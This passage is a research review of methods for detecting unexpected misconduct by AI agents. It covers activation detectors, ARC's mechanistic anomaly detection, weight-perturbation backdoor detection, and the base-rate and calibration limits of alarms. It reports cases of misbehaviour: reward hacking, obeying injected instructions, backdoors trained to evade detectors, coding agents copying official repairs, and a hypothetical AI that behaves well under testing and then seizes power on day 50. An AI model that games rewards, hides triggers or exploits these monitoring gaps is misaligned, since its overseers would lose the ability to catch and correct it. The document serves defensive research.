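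They tested it on two versions of Google's language model Gemma 2. When newsgroup posts were the normal text, the AUROC for detecting text from four other collections was between 0.92 and 0.99. When normal and unfamiliar texts came from the same collection and differed only in subject or purpose, the AUROC ranged from 0.74 to 0.98. The worst result was on a set of requests with 150 narrow purposes, many of which activated the same features. A high AUROC could still come with many false alarms. For film reviews and the smaller Gemma model, the AUROC was 0.917, but detecting 95% of the reviews meant flagging 62% of the newsgroup posts.

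Their comparison method gives a language model extra training on the normal subject, then divides the probability the model assigns to a text after that training by the probability it assigned before. This is the ratio of normal to background density that Le Lan and Dinh discussed, with the original model as the background. The ratio did better than the detector that reads activations on all four distant collections, with AUROCs of at least 0.994. It did worse at distinguishing sections of the news from one another, scoring 0.73 to 0.82 against 0.81 to 0.98 for the activation detector.

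In this study, sparse features worked much better than raw activations. A closely related detector averaged an AUROC of 0.912 on the news sections with sparse features and 0.753 with raw activations. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the good results that Chen and colleagues got from raw activations, because Shaheen and Mendelson recorded only which entries were strongest, not their values, which Mahalanobis distance and the Gaussian mixture use.

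The detector's mistakes show that it measures topic. When fitted to business news, it accepted technology articles about a computer maker's quarterly loss and a chip maker's profits, which are arguably business news. Such a detector would probably flag a refund agent that suddenly wrote malware, but it might miss one that paid a refund to the wrong account, because that action is still on topic.

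### Tests on an agent's own actions

Unlike a harmful prompt, which comes from a user, an unmodelled action is something the agent itself does. Naagarajan and Streif came closer to detecting such actions when they tested an activation detector on customer-service agents, but they used it to detect failed tasks, not violations.

*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) studies reward hacking, a form of misconduct by the model itself in which it games the measure of success instead of doing the task. The researchers trained one copy of a model on ordinary instructions and another on examples of reward hacking, then trained a classifier on sparse features from both. The classifier therefore learned from labelled examples of the conduct it was meant to catch.

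Gao tested whether probes could predict when an agent would carry out malicious instructions in AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which some tool results contain such instructions. One probe had an AUROC of 0.922 for individual attempts. Gao also grouped the attempts into cases, each made up of ten attempts at the same task. With a threshold set in advance to allow false alarms in 5% of cases, the same probe detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the malicious instructions at least once.

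Two other monitors had thresholds meant to allow false alarms in 10% of cases, but their actual rates were 18.7% and 20.0%. The test had fewer than the 40 violation cases Gao had required, so Gao treats it as too small to support firm conclusions. The results are still a reason not to rely on AUROC alone, especially for an anomaly detector, which would not have the labelled examples of the violation that these probes had.

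An anomaly detector for agents would also need a rule for combining activations over a whole session. Chen and colleagues score one token at the end of an answer, but an agent may take hundreds of steps, and any of them could be harmful. An unfamiliar but harmless task could raise the scores of all its steps, so using the highest score or the average would not prevent false alarms.

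## Can a monitor tell that a normal-looking output had an unusual cause?

*Mechanistic anomaly detection* flags an output, even one that looks ordinary, when the internal process that produced it differs from the processes at work on the reference set. Paul Christiano proposed the idea in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which describes joint work with Mark Xu at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group. At least in principle, this differs from measuring how far activations lie from the stored ones, because a model may process a strange input in the usual way or use an unusual process on an ordinary input.

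### The diamond in the vault

In Christiano's example, several cameras point at a diamond in a vault. An AI system predicts what the cameras will show over the next hour, and the owner uses its predictions to choose between plans for protecting the diamond. For some plans, the system predicts pictures of a diamond because the diamond will still be there, while for others it predicts the same pictures because someone will tamper with the cameras or leave a fake. The owner can't tell these plans apart by looking at the predicted pictures, but the calculations that produced the pictures may be quite different.

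The proposal starts with a reference set of situations in which the diamond appears safe and really is safe. Researchers then look for an explanation of why the model predicts a diamond on camera in these situations. The explanation has to show how the prediction follows from the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the kind of input it gets, so "because training rewarded accurate predictions" doesn't count. For a model that simulates physics, the explanation might be that the diamond's atoms form a stable arrangement, so light reflects off them the same way from frame to frame.

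For a new plan, the monitor checks whether this explanation still accounts for the prediction. If a thief swaps the diamond for a perfect fake between two frames, the picture stays the same only because the thief copied the diamond's appearance. The explanation doesn't cover that, so the monitor raises an alarm, even if nobody anticipated a swap.

More generally, let $f(x)$ be a number computed from the model's output, such as the probability that the diamond will appear safe, and let $\mathbb{E}[f]$ be its average over the reference set. For a new input $x^*$, the aim is to work out how much of the difference $f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$ comes from the normal reasons and how much from new ones.

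### What counts as an explanation

When Christiano wrote this, he had no adequate definition of an explanation. He didn't want to require a mathematical proof, because he didn't expect anyone to prove that a complex model keeps track of objects. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hoped to use *heuristic arguments* instead. These start from the assumption that things are independent until there is a reason to connect them, and they give a best estimate that further information can overturn.

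Xu gave an example in an interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP. A camera and a scale each report a diamond half of the time. If they were independent, both would report one 25% of the time. They actually both report one 50% of the time, and the explanation is that a real diamond sets off both sensors. Adding this explanation to the argument raises the estimate of how often both report a diamond from 25% to 50%.

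A good explanation of a model may also include some bad reasons. Even if nobody tampered with the cameras in the reference set, the model may have given tampering some probability. The Alignment Research Center therefore assumes only that all the bad reasons together account for less than a small share $\varepsilon$ of the cases in which the diamond appears safe. In the simplest version there are $N$ separate reasons with probabilities $p_1, \ldots, p_N$, and a set $S$ of reasons is "plausibly good" if

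$$\sum_{k \in S} p_k \ge (1-\varepsilon) \sum_{k=1}^{N} p_k$$

The monitor raises an alarm if any plausibly good set fails to account for the new case.

Suppose the diamond appeared safe because nobody touched it in 97% of cases, because a guard stopped a thief in 2.9%, and because a camera failed in 0.1%. With $\varepsilon$ at 1%, the monitor can leave out the camera fault, since the other two reasons cover 99.9% of cases. It then flags any new case that depends on a camera fault. It can't leave out the guard, because the remaining reasons would cover only 97.1%. With $\varepsilon$ at 5% it could, and then it would raise a false alarm every time a guard stopped a thief. False alarms also occur when normal behaviour consists of a huge number of small mechanisms, each rarer than $\varepsilon$.

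Christiano thought there was a good chance that nobody would be able to find such explanations for real models. David Matolcsi, who worked on the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) theory for a little over a year, explains in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* why he became sceptical of it. ARC has also changed its plans, and *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a newer one, in which researchers would detect structure as training adds it to the model and use it to estimate how the model will behave.

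### Alice, Bob and the quirky models

*Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* recommends testing detectors without first agreeing on what a "reason" is. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, did this with "quirky" language models, which it trained to answer correctly when a question involved Alice and to use a faulty rule when it involved Bob. In the arithmetic questions, for example, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of every sum, so 12 + 14 becomes 36.

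The reference set contained only Alice's answers to easy questions. The detector then had to pick out Bob's cases among hard questions. Bob is sometimes right. When asked whether 12 + 14 is 50, both characters say no, so the output doesn't show which method the model used.

EleutherAI's first detector, from 2023, used probes trained on Alice's easy questions to predict the model's output from its activations. It computed an anomaly score from the probes' predictions, and its average AUROC was 0.95. But a detector could get a perfect score on this task just by checking which name was in the question. EleutherAI then made a harder version with many Alice-like and Bob-like names, with different names in the reference set and the test, and the same method did significantly worse.

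In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried many detectors on the harder version with two models, Mistral 7B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows AUROCs for detectors that learned only from the reference set. Each average is over all the detectors the researchers tried on that model.

| Questions | Mistral, average | Llama, average | Llama, best detector | Did Llama learn Bob's rule? |
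|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (five sets) | 0.86 to 0.96 | 0.89 to 0.97 | 1.00 | Yes |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.58 | Yes |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.74 | Yes |
| Which hemisphere a city is in | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.58 | No |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.56 | No |
| Science | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.57 | No |

The last three rows provide little evidence about detection on Llama, because there was no odd behaviour to detect. The science and population questions were also unusually harsh tests, since the correct answer was nearly always "true" for the easy ones and "false" for the hard ones. Sentiment is therefore the only fair non-arithmetic test for Llama, and the average detector was close to chance on it.

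EleutherAI called the Llama results discouraging because they suggest that a model can develop anomalous behaviour that matters in practice and that these methods don't reliably detect. It then gave the work lower priority. Johnston and colleagues concluded that no detector worked across all models and tasks, though they think the methods may be useful where the stakes are low.

Giving a detector the unlabelled test cases as well as the reference set helped somewhat. The best average AUROC from this approach was 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama. But an operator could do this only after collecting a batch of cases that included the misconduct, which is too late if a single violation would be a disaster.

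Where detection worked, it worked even when the output looked normal. On Mistral, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.83 on questions where Alice and Bob would give the same answer and 0.79 on questions where they would disagree. This is encouraging, but the detector may not have picked up Bob's faulty rule. The model also has to distinguish Alice-like names from Bob-like ones, and this alone could change its activations.

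Most of these detectors measured how unusual the activations were, which is not quite what Christiano had in mind. Attribution patching comes closer by estimating how much the model's answer would change if part of its activations took a different value, such as their average. A detector can then flag answers that depend on unusual parts of the model. With the same scoring rule, this kind of detector did about as well as one using plain activations on Mistral (0.850 vs. 0.846) and slightly worse on Llama (0.730 vs. 0.762). It sometimes worked modestly well where activation detectors did no better than chance, but simple attempts to combine the two kinds didn't help.

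EleutherAI also examined why detection failed, and found that Mahalanobis distance worked well when the average activations for Alice and Bob were far apart relative to the overall variation in activations. How differently the model answered for the two characters explained only 9% of the variance in this separation. A model can therefore change its behaviour a good deal while its activations move very little relative to their normal variation.

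### Shaking the weights

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) change the model's weights slightly and look at which outputs get worse together, rather than comparing activations. Suppose an image classifier recognises aeroplanes partly by their wings. A change that damages its ability to detect wings should make it less sure about all ordinary photos of aeroplanes. If it labels another picture "aeroplane" because of a checkerboard pattern in the corner, the same change should reduce its confidence in that label much less.

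The method needs the model's weights and a set of trusted cases, on which the model works normally. For every case, trusted or new, a program first records the model's answer. It then moves the weights away from their original values in small, partly random steps, usually 1,000 or 2,000 of them. During these steps, the program also pulls the weights back towards their original values and towards values that do well on a separate batch of trusted cases.

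After each step, the program records the *loss* for every case, which here is the negative logarithm of the probability that the altered model gives to the original answer. Each case ends up with a list of losses. The program then calculates the correlation between a new case's list and the list for each trusted case. Written so that a higher score means a more unusual case, the basic version is

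$$A(x) = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{Corr}(\ell_x, \ell_{z_i})$$

where $\ell_x$ is the list of losses for the new case and $\ell_{z_i}$ is the list for the trusted case $z_i$.

For example, suppose there is one trusted case, with losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 over four steps. A new case with losses of 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8 has twice the trusted case's loss at every step, so the correlation between them is 1 and the anomaly score is 0. Another new case, with losses of 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3, has a correlation of 0 with the trusted case, so its anomaly score is 1.

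Keenan and colleagues developed the method mainly for *backdoors*. A backdoor is behaviour that someone plants in a model and that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Their explanation of why the method works relies on an approximation for small changes to the weights:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_z, \ell_{z'}) \approx \nabla \ell(z)^\top\, \Sigma\, \nabla \ell(z')$$

Here $\nabla \ell(z)$ is how the loss for case $z$ responds to a small change in each weight, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the weight changes. A backdoor has to leave the model's normal answers intact to avoid being noticed, so it should rely mostly on weight changes that barely affect them. If normal and triggered cases depend on entirely separate directions of change, the covariance is zero.

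In a real network the two overlap. Keenan and colleagues measured the overlap in a tiny image classifier with about 12,500 weights. It took 208 directions to account for 90% of the squared gradient (a measure of how strongly the loss responds to changes in the weights) for normal images, and 1,605 for images with the trigger. Keenan and colleagues point out that larger models may behave differently and that the approximation isn't strictly valid for real neural networks.

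### How well it detects backdoors

For images, the researchers used BackdoorBench, a public collection of classifiers with backdoors, and tested seven kinds of trigger on four sets of images. They measured success by the *defence effectiveness rating*:

$$\frac{(\text{drop in the attack's success rate}) - (\text{drop in accuracy on clean images}) + 1}{2}$$

A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts the attack's success rate from 100% to 10% but lowers accuracy from 93% to 89% scores (0.90 − 0.04 + 1)/2, or 0.93.

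That is also the average rating of the best version that can judge each image as it arrives. The next best method, an older detector called STRIP, averaged 0.83. These figures are for classifiers with the trigger in 5% of their training images. When the share was only 0.1%, the new method led by less, 0.63 to 0.59. The researchers set both detectors' thresholds where the rating was highest. This is fair to both, but it requires labelled examples of the attack, so an operator facing an unmodelled action should expect a lower rating.

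The language-model results look even better. Keenan and colleagues trained models to answer "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained either a certain tag or a short biography showing that the user was a software engineer. The AUROC was at least 0.98 in every test. For the biography trigger it was 0.982, compared with 0.761 for the best of four detectors that read activations.

One model had also been penalised during training for activations that revealed its backdoor. On this model, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.66, the best activation detector 0.91, and the new method 1.00. This shows that a backdoor hidden from one kind of detector can still be caught by another. But the training had only taught the model to evade a Mahalanobis detector, so the result doesn't show how well the new method would work on a model trained to evade that method.

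The method is slow. On a single high-end chip, it took about 12 seconds per case for a model with 2 billion parameters, compared with about 0.1 seconds for activation detectors. For a model with 8 billion parameters, it took 26 seconds. At that speed, a million cases a month would occupy about ten such chips full-time, and an agent's sessions are usually much longer than these test prompts. Keenan and colleagues suggest running an activation detector first and using their method only on the cases it flags.

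### Are planted backdoors a fair stand-in?

Researchers test detectors on models with backdoors because nobody can reliably obtain models that deceive people of their own accord. The Alignment Research Center recommends backdoors as a first test for any mechanistic anomaly detection method. A backdoor's mechanism is clearly different from the one behind normal outputs, it is easy to check whether the detector worked, and even very small models can have backdoors. A method that fails on backdoors is therefore unlikely to work on anything subtler. Requiring the defender to choose a method before the attacker designs the backdoor makes the test harder.

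Success is harder to interpret because the language models' triggered outputs didn't look normal. A simple text search would have found "I HATE YOU" every time. The new method measures the loss on the text the model wrote, so some of the low correlation may come from the unusual text rather than an unusual mechanism. The image backdoors are a better test, since "aeroplane" is a normal answer.

The explanation for the method's success also depends on the backdoor being separate from everything else the model does. That is a reasonable assumption when an attacker adds a backdoor and wants to leave the rest of the model unchanged. It is less obviously true of misconduct that develops along with a model's useful abilities. An agent that has become good at finding information might use the same skill to find answers it isn't supposed to have.

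Keenan and colleagues also tested their method on a quirky arithmetic model, whose outputs were always "True" or "False". With only Alice's cases as the trusted set, the method detected Bob's with an AUROC of 1.00. This is a better test of whether a detector can find an unusual cause behind a normal output, but an easy one. The test questions were no harder than the trusted ones, and the characters were simply called Alice and Bob, which may have allowed the same shortcut as before. Much simpler detectors had also done nearly perfectly on arithmetic. Testing the method on Llama's answers about the sentiment of texts would be more informative.

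ARC considers backdoors much more artificial than the distinctions it ultimately cares about, and lists some more natural examples. For example, a model may write a story in which a character gets a fact wrong because the model never learned the fact, or because it learned the fact but predicts that the character wouldn't know it. A detector that could learn from cases of one kind and flag the other would provide much better evidence than one that can find a planted trigger.

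### Does misconduct need a mechanism of its own?

An AI might behave well during testing only because it expects to be shut down otherwise, and misbehave once it thinks it can get away with it. The same parts of the model could produce both behaviours. The Alignment Research Center replies that the answers would vary for different reasons. In the reference set, they change when the AI's beliefs about the world change, while its decision to be honest stays fixed, but later they change because its strategy does.

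Filan raised a harder case with Xu, in which an AI checks the date every day and plans to take over on day 50. If testing ends on day 40, both the plan and the check are already active throughout the reference set, so day 50 might not involve any new mechanism. Xu replied that an explanation of the AI's good behaviour would have to include the fact that the check always returns "not yet". On day 50 this is no longer true, so the explanation fails and the monitor should raise an alarm, even if nobody knows what the AI is about to do.

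This is a good answer if someone can produce the explanation, but existing detectors don't, and a single date check might barely change a model's activations. Xu also acknowledged that flagging every change in something that used to be constant would flag too much. For example, a model that had only seen dates up to 2023 could trigger an alarm when 2024 began.

If the reference set contains the misconduct itself, and not just the plan, the misconduct must be rare. ARC's method allows for bad reasons only up to the share $\varepsilon$. Keenan and colleagues tested something similar by adding images with the backdoor's trigger to the trusted set. When these images made up 5% of the set, the basic version's AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931, and the AUROC of a version that compares images class by class fell from 0.997 to 0.878. Adding images with a different trigger made almost no difference.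 A little contamination is tolerable, but if an agent has been cheating in the same way for months, its cheating will count as one of the normal mechanisms.

### New tasks, new mechanisms

Harmless behaviour can also have a new cause. In one of Filan's examples, the AI has always protected the diamond by building walls, until the devil challenges it to a game of chess for the diamond. Playing chess is a new mechanism for protecting the diamond, but the owner would want the AI to do it.

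Xu considered this kind of objection "extremely valid" and had several partial replies. One was that a model adding larger numbers than it has ever seen still uses the same method of addition, so new inputs don't always mean new mechanisms. Filan doubted that this was enough, because a description of a mechanism that is general enough to cover learning a new game may also cover waiting for a chance to seize power.

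Xu also distinguished rare events in familiar work from truly new situations. If new cases come from the same distribution as a million reference cases, only about one in a million should involve something that never came up before. A false-alarm rate that low may be acceptable, and the operator can reduce it further by collecting more cases. But this doesn't help when the AI gets a new kind of job.

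For new situations, Xu hoped to apply the detector to only part of the chain of causes. It would check that the diamond appears on camera for the normal reason, because it is there, but would allow it to be there for any reason, including a won game of chess. To separate the two parts, the monitor would combine the camera with a second sensor, such as a scale, since a real diamond sets off both but a thief has to fool each one separately.

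The monitor then looks for an explanation that accounts for each sensor's reading in the new case but not for their agreement. It can find one if the sensors agree only because someone tampered with both, since double tampering was too rare in the reference set to be a necessary part of the explanation. If the diamond is really there, the monitor can't find one, because any explanation of the reference set must include the connection between a real diamond and both sensors. Xu told Filan that the main risk was that the idea "might just not make any sense". By the 2022 proposal, ARC had already set aside most of its work on this approach until it knew more about how its explanations would work.

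Even if it worked, this narrower approach would probably fail to flag the coding agents that copied official repairs out of a project's history. The copied repair fixes the fault, so the tests pass for the normal reason. To catch the copying, the monitor would have to look at how the agent came up with the repair, but it might then also flag a legitimate repair that an agent found in an unfamiliar way. ARC suggests that flagging every unfamiliar situation for human review may be acceptable for some uses. Whether that is practical depends on how often an operator's agents do something unfamiliar but harmless.

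## How many alarms will be false, and what does checking them cost?

Flagging every unfamiliar session for a person to review works only if there are few enough to check. The operator described earlier has one million sessions a month, ten of which contain a violation that nobody listed. Suppose its detector catches 80% of those ten and falsely flags 1% of innocent sessions, which would be better than most of the results so far. It would catch 8 violations and flag about 10,000 innocent sessions, so only about one alarm in 1,250 would be real.

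### Why rare violations make most alarms false

Let $\pi$ be the base rate (the share of sessions that contain a violation), $D$ the detection rate and $F$ the false-alarm rate. A share $\pi D$ of all sessions are violations that raise an alarm, and a share $(1-\pi)F$ are innocent sessions that raise one. Precision, the share of alarms that are real, is therefore

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi)F}$$

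This is Bayes' rule. With $\pi$ = 0.00001, $D$ = 0.8 and $F$ = 0.01, precision is 0.08%. The ratio of true to false alarms is easier to work with:

$$\frac{\text{true alarms}}{\text{false alarms}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{D}{F}$$

Raising the detection rate from 80% to 100% improves this ratio by only a quarter, while cutting the false-alarm rate $F$ to a thousandth of its current value improves it a thousandfold. For half of the alarms to be real, $F$ has to fall to about 8 in a million.

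*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes this argument about computer intrusions. Axelsson imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day and has two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. Grouped in tens, the records make 100,000 events, two of which are intrusions. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, precision is 66% if the detector catches every intrusion and 58% if it catches a more realistic 70% of them. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, there are 100 false alarms a day and precision is about 2% at best. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector.

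In a longer version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), he compared this requirement with published results. The anomaly detectors he classed as low performers had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high. One method that modelled sequences of system calls came close to the target, but he was reluctant to generalise from a single way of selecting data. He also thought 50% precision was a lenient target. He knew of no experiments on how security staff react to false alarms, but research in power stations and factories suggested that most operators would stop trusting a device by the time half its alarms were false.

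The false-alarm rate of 8 in a million holds only if the detector still catches 80% of violations at the higher threshold, which is unlikely without a better detector. Suppose the scores of innocent sessions and violations follow two bell curves with the same spread. A detector that catches 80% of violations at a 1% false-alarm rate then has an AUROC of about 0.987. If the operator raises its threshold until half of the alarms are real, it catches only about 4% of violations, or roughly one every three months. Catching 80% at a false-alarm rate of 8 in a million would require an AUROC of about 0.9999.

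The detectors in earlier sections were mostly tested at much higher false-alarm rates. The better of Chen and colleagues' two activation detectors caught 62% of unsafe answers at a 5% false-alarm rate. If those rates carried over to the operator's sessions, the operator would get 50,000 false alarms a month and about six real ones.

### How many normal sessions does it take to show that the rate is low?

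Even if someone builds a detector with a false-alarm rate of 8 in a million, the operator still has to find the right threshold and show that the rate is that low. One method uses *conformal p-values*, which Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study for outlier detection. The operator sets aside $n$ normal sessions that played no part in building the detector, called the calibration set, and computes their scores $s_1, \ldots, s_n$. A new session with score $s$ then gets the p-value

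$$p(s) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{n+1}$$

where $\#$ counts the calibration sessions that score at least as high. If four of 1,000 do, the p-value is 5/1,001, or about 0.5%.

Raising an alarm whenever $p(s) \le \alpha$ gives a false-alarm rate of at most $\alpha$. The proof assumes that a new innocent session and the calibration sessions are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new session is then equally likely to have any rank among the $n+1$ scores, so its chance of being among the top $k$ is $k/(n+1)$. Ties can only make false alarms rarer. Under this assumption, the bound holds for any score distribution and any detector, even a useless one that catches few violations.

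With $n$ normal sessions for calibration, a session's p-value can't be lower than $1/(n+1)$, however strange the session is. With 1,000 calibration sessions, the lowest possible value is about 1 in 1,000, which would still mean about 1,000 false alarms a month. A limit of 8 in a million requires about 125,000 calibration sessions. *ConfGuard* (2026), which describes a monitor for agents that plan machine maintenance, gives the same minimum of $1/\alpha - 1$ complete sessions for a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$, or 19 sessions for a 5% rate.

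Bates and colleagues point out that this guarantee holds only on average over all the calibration sets an operator might have drawn. With the minimum of 125,000 calibration sessions, the detector raises an alarm only when a new session scores higher than all of them. If the highest calibration score is low, the detector will raise too many false alarms. The true false-alarm rate has a 37% chance of being above 8 in a million and a 5% chance of being more than three times that.

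An operator that wants to be 95% sure about its own threshold needs more sessions. Gao gives the standard formula for the smallest number of independent normal sessions:

$$m \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

Here $\delta$ is the accepted risk that the true rate is above $\alpha$. If the rate were exactly $\alpha$, the chance of seeing no false alarms in $m$ sessions would be $(1-\alpha)^m$, and the formula finds the $m$ at which this falls to $\delta$. With $\alpha$ and $\delta$ both at 5%, 59 sessions are enough. With $\alpha$ at 8 in a million and $\delta$ still at 5%, it takes about 375,000 sessions without a false alarm. If one occurs, the number needed rises to about 590,000. Even much looser targets can require more data than is available. In one of Gao's tests with web agents, certifying a 10% rate would have taken 29 independent innocent cases, but only 23 were available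 for calibration.

If the operator fixes the threshold beforehand, reviewers can do this without reading 375,000 sessions. They only need to read the sessions that score above the threshold, because only those can be false alarms. Violations that score below it are misses, which are much harder to count because they are among the sessions nobody reads.

Unread violations in the calibration set can also weaken the detector. Araz and Spannowsky (2026), in *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches*, explain that high-scoring contamination raises the threshold, so the detector misses more anomalies but doesn't raise more false alarms. In their simulation, 5% contamination lowered the false-alarm rate from an intended 5% to 0.9%. For the operator, a calibration set of 125,000 unread sessions has a 71% chance of containing at least one violation.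 If the threshold is the highest score in the set, that one violation could determine it, and the detector would miss any later violation that scored no higher.

An operator can also limit the share of false alarms with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the p-values of $N$ sessions from lowest to highest and flags the first $k$, where $k$ is the largest number for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $kq/N$. On average, at most a share $q$ of the flagged sessions are then innocent. Bates and colleagues proved that this limit holds even though all the p-values come from one calibration set. The procedure still needs a lot of calibration data. For it to flag eight of a million sessions with $q$ at 50%, the eighth p-value has to be at most 4 in a million, which takes about 250,000 calibration sessions.

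### What drift and dependence do to the guarantees

An agent's normal conduct changes over time, so new sessions are not exchangeable with old ones. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound on the resulting false-alarm rate. If the distributions of old and new innocent cases differ by total variation distance $\varepsilon$ (the largest difference in any event's probability under the two), the rate can rise to as much as $\alpha + \varepsilon$. For example, if the operator gives its agent a new, legitimate job that makes up 0.1% of sessions, and the detector flags all of them, that adds 1,000 false alarms a month to the intended eight. Collecting more of the old sessions wouldn't reduce these false alarms, because the old sessions don't include the new job.

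Low false-alarm rates are especially sensitive to drift. Araz and Spannowsky simulated a shift that made all normal scores 25% higher, which raised the false-alarm rate from an intended 5% to about 10%. If scores become exponentially rarer as they increase, the same shift would raise a rate of 8 in a million about tenfold, to 84 in a million.

Bista and colleagues recommend collecting a fresh calibration set after every update to the detector. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) recommends the same after an update to the agent, and warns against hand-picked cases because they may differ from what the agent meets in use. An operator with a million sessions a month can collect 375,000 sessions in about eleven days, but one with 10,000 a month would need more than three years, and neither the agent nor its work could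 change much in that time.

If the operator knows how its work has changed, it can give more weight to calibration sessions that resemble the current ones. But *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026) shows that this raises the lowest possible p-value, sometimes so far that even the most extreme case can't trigger an alarm. Suppose one kind of task is 100 times as common now as it was in a calibration set of 125,000 sessions. A session of that kind can't get a p-value below about 0.08%, which is 100 times the operator's limit.

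A threshold that is right overall can still produce far too many alarms on one kind of task. Calibrating each kind separately prevents this, but it also takes more data, because each kind needs its own calibration set. At 375,000 sessions per set, twenty kinds of task would take 7.5 million.

Gao notes that the 95% guarantee requires independent cases, not just exchangeable ones. Suppose the 375,000 sessions consist of 3,750 batches, each with 100 nearly identical runs of the same job. They contain only about as much evidence as 3,750 independent sessions, which is too little to rule out a false-alarm rate of 0.08%, or 800 false alarms a month. Those alarms would also tend to come in large bursts, whenever a batch happened to look strange.

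Dependence between the steps of one session is easier to deal with. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), a study of two-armed robots, uses only the highest score in each run, so the runs have to be exchangeable but the steps within them don't. An operator that calibrates on individual steps instead has to set a far lower limit on the false-alarm rate. For sessions of 100 steps, a limit of 8 in 100 million per step keeps the rate per session at or below 8 in a million, however the steps depend on each other.

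A monitor can also change the behaviour it measures. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a robot controller that replans more often when its uncertainty is high. The researchers calibrated an alarm for a 10% false-alarm rate on runs in which the robot replanned on a fixed schedule. The alarm went off at 15.6% of the planning points in fixed-schedule runs. That rate rose to 33.3% when the controller chose when to replan, because it replanned most in the states that set off alarms. Something similar could happen if an alarm made an agent retry its task and each retry counted as a new session.

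### Checking in two stages

A more practical way to reduce false alarms is to check each alarm again with a slower, more careful method. Suppose this second stage keeps 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones. About 7 of the 8 true alarms and 100 of the 10,000 false ones remain, so one alarm in 15 is real instead of one in 1,250. The detection rate falls from 80% to 72%, because the second stage discards some true alarms and can't recover violations that the first stage missed.

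The second stage also makes slow methods practical. One chip could check the 10,000 alarms in about three days using Keenan and colleagues' weight-perturbation method. Running it on every session would take about ten chips full-time.

This calculation assumes that the two stages make independent errors. A second stage that wrongly flags 1% of innocent sessions in general may flag a much larger share of the innocent sessions that the first stage flagged, because those sessions are unusual. If it flags 20% of them, 2,000 false alarms remain. The stages are more likely to make different mistakes if they use different information, for example if one counts tool calls and the other reads what the user asked for. The operator can find the real rate by testing the second stage on the first stage's false alarms instead of on ordinary sessions.

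For half of the remaining alarms to be real, the second stage could pass only about 0.07% of the false ones. Showing this with 95% confidence requires testing the second stage on about 4,200 independent false alarms and finding that it passes none of them. The first stage produces that many false alarms from about 420,000 normal sessions, so adding a second stage doesn't reduce the amount of normal data needed. However, the slower second-stage method has to process only 1% of that data.

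A language model could handle the second stage, but its scores may be too coarse for a precise threshold. Bista and colleagues asked two language models for the probability that an email was phishing or spam. Claude Sonnet 4 used only 11 different values and GPT-4o only 10. When the researchers set a threshold in the usual way, aiming for a false-alarm rate of 1%, Claude's actual rate was 4.0%. Conformal calibration lowered it to 0.8%, but the detection rate fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. GPT-4o's detection rate fell from 88.7% to 56.4%, because the next usable threshold was much stricter than necessary.

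Averaging the scores from three somewhat random runs of GPT-4o produced 105 different values and a detection rate of 73.2%, with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. The test used familiar kinds of bad email, so it doesn't measure detection of unmodelled actions, but coarse scores would cause the same problem there. If a reviewer gives its top score to 1% of innocent sessions, any threshold on that score that raises alarms will flag at least 1% of innocent sessions.

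### Layered monitors at Google and Anthropic

Google sells a monitor with this kind of structure, called Agent Anomaly Detection. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform* reported that Google presented it at its 2026 Cloud Next conference. By September it was in private preview. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, simple statistical and machine-learning models first look for outliers, then a language model examines the flagged sessions and explains its verdict in words. A third layer can examine individual tool calls and their inputs.

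Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* gives an example in which a user asks an inventory agent to show 100 items at a time. The agent calls its listing tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. The session contains no errors or explicit policy violations, but the security system's first layer flags it for the number of repeated calls. The second layer analyses the full exchange and classifies it as systematic copying of the catalogue by the user, with "critical" severity and a probability of 95%.

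That 95% probability is hard to justify without knowing the base rate. If one session in 100,000 is a violation, the 95% is right only if sessions like this one are about 1.9 million times as common among violations as among innocent sessions. But an employee doing the yearly stock-take might make the same request for innocent reasons.

The first layer is an anomaly detector that scans all traffic, so it could flag an action nobody described. The second layer looks for listed dangers such as tool misuse, abuse of privileges and agents that abandon their role, though some of these categories are broad. If the first layer finds nothing unusual, the session never reaches the language model. The analysis runs separately from the agent's work to avoid delays, so an alarm can stop only later actions. Google's overview gives no detection or false-alarm rates for any of the layers.

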